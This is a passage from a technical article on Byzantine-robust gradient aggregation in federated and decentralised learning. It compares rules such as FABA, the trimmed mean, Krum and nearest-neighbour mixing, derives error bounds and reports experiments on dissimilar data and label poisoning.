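Examining the first honest removal avoids the limit, because the share of false vectors is then still at most α. The following bound is likewise a derivation made here. By the lemma from 2019, once FABA has removed an honest vector, everything it keeps lies within ε/(1 − 2α) of the honest mean. FABA returns the average of n − f vectors, so it has kept one false vector for every honest one it lost, and at most f of each. Each kept false vector contributes at most ε/(1 − 2α) to the error and each lost honest vector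 at most ε. The total is

error ≤ f/(n − f) · (ε/(1 − 2α) + ε) = 2αε/(1 − 2α)

for every α below one half. If FABA removes only false vectors, the error is zero. At α = 0.3 the bound is 1.5ε, compared with 6ε from the published formula.

For α up to one third, no smaller constant is possible. In the example with −1s, 0s and false values just under 1, FABA also removes all four −1s and returns 0.25. The error is 0.5 and the farthest honest value is 0.75 from the honest mean, so the ratio is 0.67, the maximum given by the formula.

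### Why the two scales do not mix

The same output, 0.25, has a ratio of 1.33 on the κ scale and 0.67 on the other. Squaring the 0.67, so that both ratios refer to squared errors, gives 0.44. A table listing 0.44 for FABA and 1.33 for Phocas would make FABA look three times as good, although the two rules do the same thing in this example.

The scales differ most when one honest worker is far from the others. If fifteen honest workers send 0 and one sends 16, the mean is 1, the variance is 15 and ε is 15. An error of 5 is a third of ε, and no rule can guarantee a smaller fraction in the worst case. But the squared error is 1.67 times the variance, which is five times the best possible κ. The error therefore looks small relative to ε when a single honest vector is far from the rest, whereas κ uses the variance, which averages over all n − f honest vectors. When noise is spread evenly over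 many coordinates, ε² is close to the variance and the two scales nearly agree.

Converting C to κ therefore gives a weak guarantee. Since ε² can be as large as n − f − 1 times the variance, FABA's constant of 0.67 guarantees only κ ≤ 6.67 for 20 workers and four attackers. FABA's true κ is at least 1.76, which is worse than Phocas's. This lower bound comes from an example in which the honest workers send −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and twelve 0s, and the attackers send four values just under 1. The average starts at 0.05, so −0.9 is slightly farther from it than the false values are, and FABA removes −0.9. The average rises to 0.1, which makes −0.8 the farthest value. FABA then removes −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 in the same way and keeps all four false values. Phocas measures every distance from the trimmed mean, which is 0, and removes the four false values.

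## 2021 to 2026: workers whose data differ

The guarantees for aggregation rules bound the error in terms of the spread of the honest vectors. When all workers draw on the same pool of data, larger mini-batches or momentum reduce this spread. But when hospitals or phones train a model together, each keeps its own data, and the data differ between them. Each honest worker then has its own cost function, and even its exact gradient differs from the average of all honest gradients. Neither larger mini-batches nor momentum reduces G², the variance of the exact honest gradients around their average.

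### How a rule deletes a rare class

Suppose 20 honest workers with equal amounts of data train a model that ignores the images and learns only how common each class is. Two workers hold all the images of a rare class and nothing else. The other 18 have the same mix of the remaining classes. Each worker's gradient for the rare class's parameter is the probability that the model gives this class minus the class's share of that worker's data.

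If the model gives the rare class a probability of 5%, 18 workers send 0.05 and two send −0.95. The average is −0.05, so a server that averages raises the parameter until the probability reaches the true share of 10%.

A server that guards against two Byzantine workers gets 0.05 instead, whether it uses the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Phocas, Krum or FABA. The trimmed mean drops both values of −0.95 and two of the others, and FABA removes the two workers that sent −0.95. The server therefore lowers the parameter in every round, and the probability falls towards zero even though no worker has attacked.

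A cleverer rule would not help here. The other 18 workers agree exactly, so any rule with a finite κ must return their value.

Real training can show a similar loss. Peng and colleagues trained small neural networks on MNIST with ten workers, including some runs in which all ten had correct labels. In those runs, when the workers had similar data, the plain mean reached 94.4% accuracy, the trimmed mean 94.3% and FABA 94.1%. When the digits were split very unevenly across workers, the mean still reached 94.6%, but FABA fell to 86.8% and the trimmed mean to 80.1%. A model that never recognised one of the ten digits, but otherwise matched the mean, would score about 85%. FABA's result is therefore close to what one would expect if it kept discarding the only worker with a particular digit.

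### The error that no rule can avoid

The ambiguity behind the lower bound on κ also limits the trained model's accuracy. Suppose 16 of 20 workers have the cost function ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and four have ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. If the four are false, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and four of the others are false, it is 0.25. The server cannot distinguish these cases, so its answer is off by at least 0.125 in at least one of them.

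For general n and f, the same construction shows that no method can guarantee a squared gradient norm below

f/(4(n − 2f)) · G²

*Fixing by Mixing* gives the bound as an order of magnitude, (f/n)·G². For the trimmed mean, the exact κ gives a guarantee of 4f/(n − 2f) · G², which is 16 times the lower bound and depends on n and f in the same way.

Records of workers' past behaviour help when honest workers differ only by noise, but not when their data differ. A Byzantine worker can then behave in every round exactly as an honest worker with different data would.

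### Seven rules side by side

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with three workers, one of them Byzantine. One honest worker always sends the gradient w − σ, the other always sends w + σ, and the Byzantine worker copies the first. The median and the trimmed mean both return w − σ, so the model settles at σ instead of 0. Momentum does not help, because each worker's running average keeps the same offset as its individual gradients. When both honest workers instead draw their gradients at random from these two values, the error is half as large, and momentum can remove it.

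The digit-classification test, with 30 workers, five of them Byzantine, covered seven robust rules. When the workers had similar data, six rules performed well, including Phocas and FABA. The seventh, centered clipping, did worse than the others against the reversed vectors but still much better than the plain mean.

Dong and colleagues made the workers' data dissimilar by giving the images of each digit to only three workers. None of the rules then performed well, with or without momentum. This is unsurprising, because a rule that discards five vectors can discard those from all three workers that hold a given digit.

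Results were similar on a regression task with ten parameters. The workers formed three groups of ten, and each group's data followed a different distribution. The performance measure was regret, the total loss over all rounds minus that of the best fixed model. With similar data, momentum slowed the growth of regret, so the average excess loss per round tended to zero. With dissimilar data, regret grew at a steady rate even without an attack, and momentum sometimes increased it.

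### Mixing the vectors before aggregation

If the spread of the honest vectors is the problem, the server can reduce it by averaging some of the vectors with each other before it applies a robust rule. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a random version of this, called bucketing:

1. The server shuffles the n vectors and divides them into small groups, or buckets.
2. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
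3. It applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

*Fixing by Mixing* proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no chance:

1. For each vector, the server finds the n − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector by the average of these n − f vectors.
3. It applies a robust rule to the n mixed vectors.

In the earlier example, ten honest workers send −1, ten honest workers send +1 and one Byzantine worker sends +1, so the median is +1 instead of 0. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each worker's value with the average of the 20 values nearest to its own. A worker that sent +1 gets the average of eleven +1s and nine −1s, which is 0.1, and a worker that sent −1 gets 0. The median of the mixed values is 0.1, so the error falls from 1 to 0.1.

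With buckets of two and one value left over, most random groupings pair enough +1s with −1s to make the median exactly 0. But in about one round in 1,400, every pair has two equal values, and the median is +1 again. So the guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the random groupings, whereas the guarantee for nearest-neighbour mixing holds for every input.

That guarantee says that mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

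8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For a small Byzantine fraction, this is proportional to f/n, as the lower bound is. That holds even for Krum and the medians, whose own coefficients do not approach zero as f/n falls. But the formula can improve on κ only when fewer than one worker in nine is Byzantine, and it gives no better guarantee for the trimmed mean, whose κ is already the best possible.

The measured gains were much larger than this suggests. The table gives the percentage accuracy under the worst of five attacks on MNIST, with the digits split very unevenly among the workers. Four of the 17 workers were Byzantine, and all runs used momentum at the workers. Averaging without attackers reached 98.0%.

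| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

The trimmed mean on its own scored 27.5% when the attackers reversed their gradients, an attack it handles easily when workers have similar data. An optimal κ evidently does not protect a rule when the spread it multiplies is large.

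After bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean give identical results. The 17 vectors, in buckets of two, form nine buckets, of which up to four may be false. The trimmed mean therefore drops four values from each end and keeps only the middle one, which is the median.

These figures come from the paper that introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, and judging each method by its worst attack favours that technique, which was the most consistent but not always the most accurate. With the geometric median, bucketing reached 91.3% against reversed gradients, and nearest-neighbour mixing reached 86.3%. Against small shifts in every coordinate, the geometric median reached 92.0% without any mixing and 81.3% with it. Each accuracy is the highest reached during training, averaged over five runs that often differed by several points.

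Bucketing takes very little computation and reduces the work of the aggregation rule applied after it. With 32 workers in buckets of two, Krum compares 120 pairs of vectors instead of 496. But one false vector corrupts the average of its whole bucket, so with buckets of two the method can withstand attackers only up to about a quarter of the workers.

Nearest-neighbour mixing works for any f below n/2, but it needs all 496 distances and then about 700 additions per parameter to form the averages. A server that adds it to the trimmed mean or Phocas therefore does more computation than one running Multi-Krum, so these rules lose the advantage of needing little computation.

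They also lose their protection against coordinate corruption. In the earlier example with five workers and one value of −100 in each vector, every mixed vector is an average of four corrupted ones. The coordinate-wise median of the mixed vectors is −24.25 in at least four of the five coordinates, where the true gradient is 1. Bucketing avoids this because a false value corrupts only one bucket in its coordinate. If f is less than half the number of buckets, a coordinate-wise rule can still discard the corrupted values.

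### When attackers can only mislabel data

Suppose an organisation trains a spam filter on its users' mail, and a few users mark spam as legitimate. Their software still follows the protocol, but it computes gradients from wrong labels. Peng and colleagues showed that the plain mean can work better than robust aggregation rules against such label poisoning if the honest workers' data differ enough.

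The argument depends on ξ, the largest distance between an honest worker's exact gradient and the honest mean, and A, the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest mean. The plain mean of all n gradients equals the honest mean plus α times the difference between the poisoned mean and the honest mean, so its error is at most αA. A robust rule's error is at most C·ξ, where C is the rule's constant when error is measured relative to the farthest honest vector's distance from the honest mean.

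No rule can have a C below α/(1 − 2α) while α is at most one third. The mean therefore has at least as good a guarantee as any robust rule whenever

A ≤ ξ/(1 − 2α)

With one poisoned worker in ten, this allows A to be up to 1.25ξ. Under arbitrary attacks, A is unbounded and the mean has no guarantee.

Wrong labels cannot make A very large. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient from one image is, for each class, the image's pixel values times a multiplier. The multiplier is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the image is labelled as that class. A wrong label changes which class has the 1 subtracted, but every multiplier stays between -1 and 1. If every honest worker holds a single class of its own, honest gradients are about as far apart as wrong labels could put them, so A and ξ are of similar size.

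The next table gives bounds on the squared error for A = ξ. The last column uses the sharper constants derived earlier for FABA and the trimmed mean, and the published constant for centered clipping.

| Rule | Published order | Bound for α = 0.1, in units of ξ² |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | α² | 0.01 |
| FABA | α²/(1 − 3α)² | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | α²/(1 − 2α)² | 0.13 |
| Centered clipping | α | 2.4 |

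The published order for the trimmed mean is too favourable because it omits a factor in the paper's lemma that can be as large as the number of honest workers. Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that treats all workers alike can guarantee an average squared gradient norm below α²/8 times the smaller of A² and ξ². The mean is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when A is no larger than ξ.

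In the tests, one worker in ten changed each label b to 9 − b with a certain probability. A smaller Dirichlet parameter splits the digits less evenly among the workers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels changed | Mean | Centered clipping | FABA | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 93.7 | 92.3 | 90.0 | 88.9 |
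| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 93.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 77.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 72.6 |

The mean wins clearly in the most uneven split, but FABA beats it by 11 points in the third row, probably because the poisoned worker stands out from the honest ones there and FABA removes it. FABA does worse when only 60% of the labels are changed than when all of them are, presumably because an honest worker is then the farthest from the average and FABA removes that one instead. In the last row, the mean's accuracy is 85.1%, which is what 94.6% becomes when one of the ten digits is lost. If the poisoned worker held nearly all the images of its digit, no honest worker could have supplied the correct labels.

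Centered clipping came second in the most uneven split even though its bound is by far the worst, so the bound is a poor guide to its performance. On small colour photographs with one class per worker, the mean was again the best of the rules tested, and the trimmed mean failed. The mean generally remained the best in such splits when two or three of the ten workers were poisoned.

These results are an argument for plain averaging only where the operator can be sure that every worker runs the correct software.

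### FABA without a server

In a decentralised network, each worker keeps its own copy of the model. In every round, it takes a gradient step on its own data, exchanges models with its neighbours, and combines the models it receives with its own. Each worker can use FABA directly for this last step, removing one model for each neighbour it suspects may be Byzantine.

Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, identified two problems with transferring rules in this way. One is that the workers may never agree. Suppose there are two groups of four workers, with every pair linked within each group and a single link between the groups. If one group's models are all at 0 and the other's are all at 1, a worker at the link has four copies of its own group's value and one of the other's. The median returns the group's own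 value, and FABA with one removal discards the other group's value, so the groups never move towards each other.

The other problem is unequal influence. If three honest workers are connected in a line and each averages its own model with its neighbours' models, the middle worker's model enters three averages and each outer worker's model enters two. Over many rounds, the middle worker's data count one and a half times as much as each outer worker's. This hardly matters when the workers have similar data, but when their data differ, the network converges to the wrong model even without attackers.

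Wu and colleagues designed the iterative outlier scissor, a variant of FABA, to correct the second problem. The workers first agree on weights for the links such that the weights each worker gives add up to one, and so do the weights it receives. In the line of three, each link gets a weight of one third, and each outer worker gives its own model the remaining two thirds. In every round, each worker then does the following:

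1. It computes the weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models.
2. It discards the neighbour's model that is farthest from this average, but never its own.
3. It repeats these steps until it has discarded as many models as it expects Byzantine neighbours.
4. It adopts the weighted average of the remaining models, with the weights scaled up to add up to one.

A worker can safely exempt its own model because it knows that model is honest. Wu and colleagues tested the method on dissimilar data in a random network of ten honest and two Byzantine workers, where each pair had a 70% chance of a link. When the Byzantine workers sent reversed messages, the method reached the highest accuracy with little disagreement between workers, while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum did poorly. However, it does not help the two groups joined by a single link, because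 it discards the outsider just as FABA does.

Label poisoning also weakens the case for removal in networks without a server. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, published in January 2026, extends the earlier analysis to these networks. The weighted mean's squared error is of order α²A², where α is the fraction of poisoned workers in the whole network, whatever the pattern of links. The best robust rule's squared error is of order α′²ξ², where α′ is the largest fraction of poisoned workers in any honest worker's neighbourhood. FABA and the trimmed mean have an additional error from unequal influence, even when no worker is poisoned.

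Given sufficiently dissimilar data, the weighted mean can therefore do better in any of three situations:

- α is smaller than α′.
- The honest workers are connected to each other only through poisoned ones.
- The honest workers have few links to each other and α′ is high.

The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned, to classify digits and a set of photographs with 100 classes. In a densely linked network, α was 1/10 and α′ was 1/9, so the two bounds differ by a factor of only 1.2 when A = ξ. The weighted mean was among the best rules when each worker held its own classes, but FABA and the iterative outlier scissor did better when the data differed only mildly.

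The gap was wider when the workers formed a line with the poisoned worker inside it. The weighted mean did best, while FABA, the iterative outlier scissor and the trimmed mean lost a lot of accuracy. An honest worker that removes the poisoned neighbour's model cuts the network in two, and neither part learns the classes held by the other. The weighted mean keeps the two parts connected, because the poisoned worker still follows the protocol and passes on what it has learned from both sides.

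The same happened in a fan network, where the honest workers form a line and each is linked to the poisoned worker. α′ is 1/3 in this network, which is where the published guarantee for FABA ends. When the workers had similar data, all the rules came close to the attack-free result in the densely linked network and in the line, and some robust rules did better than the weighted mean in the fan.

### Which rules researchers still compare

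Researchers still use FABA as a baseline. It appears in the 2024 comparison by Peng and colleagues and in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, alongside the trimmed mean, centered clipping and LFighter, a defence that looks for clusters of poisoned gradients.

Neither comparison includes Phocas. In 2023, the seven-rule tests by Dong and colleagues and the experiments for *Flag Aggregator* included it, but *Fixing by Mixing* left it out. Among coordinate-wise rules, it has largely been replaced by the trimmed mean, which is simpler and has a κ a quarter as large.

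The trimmed mean also appears in two more recent works described earlier, *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) and *PRoVeFL* (2026).
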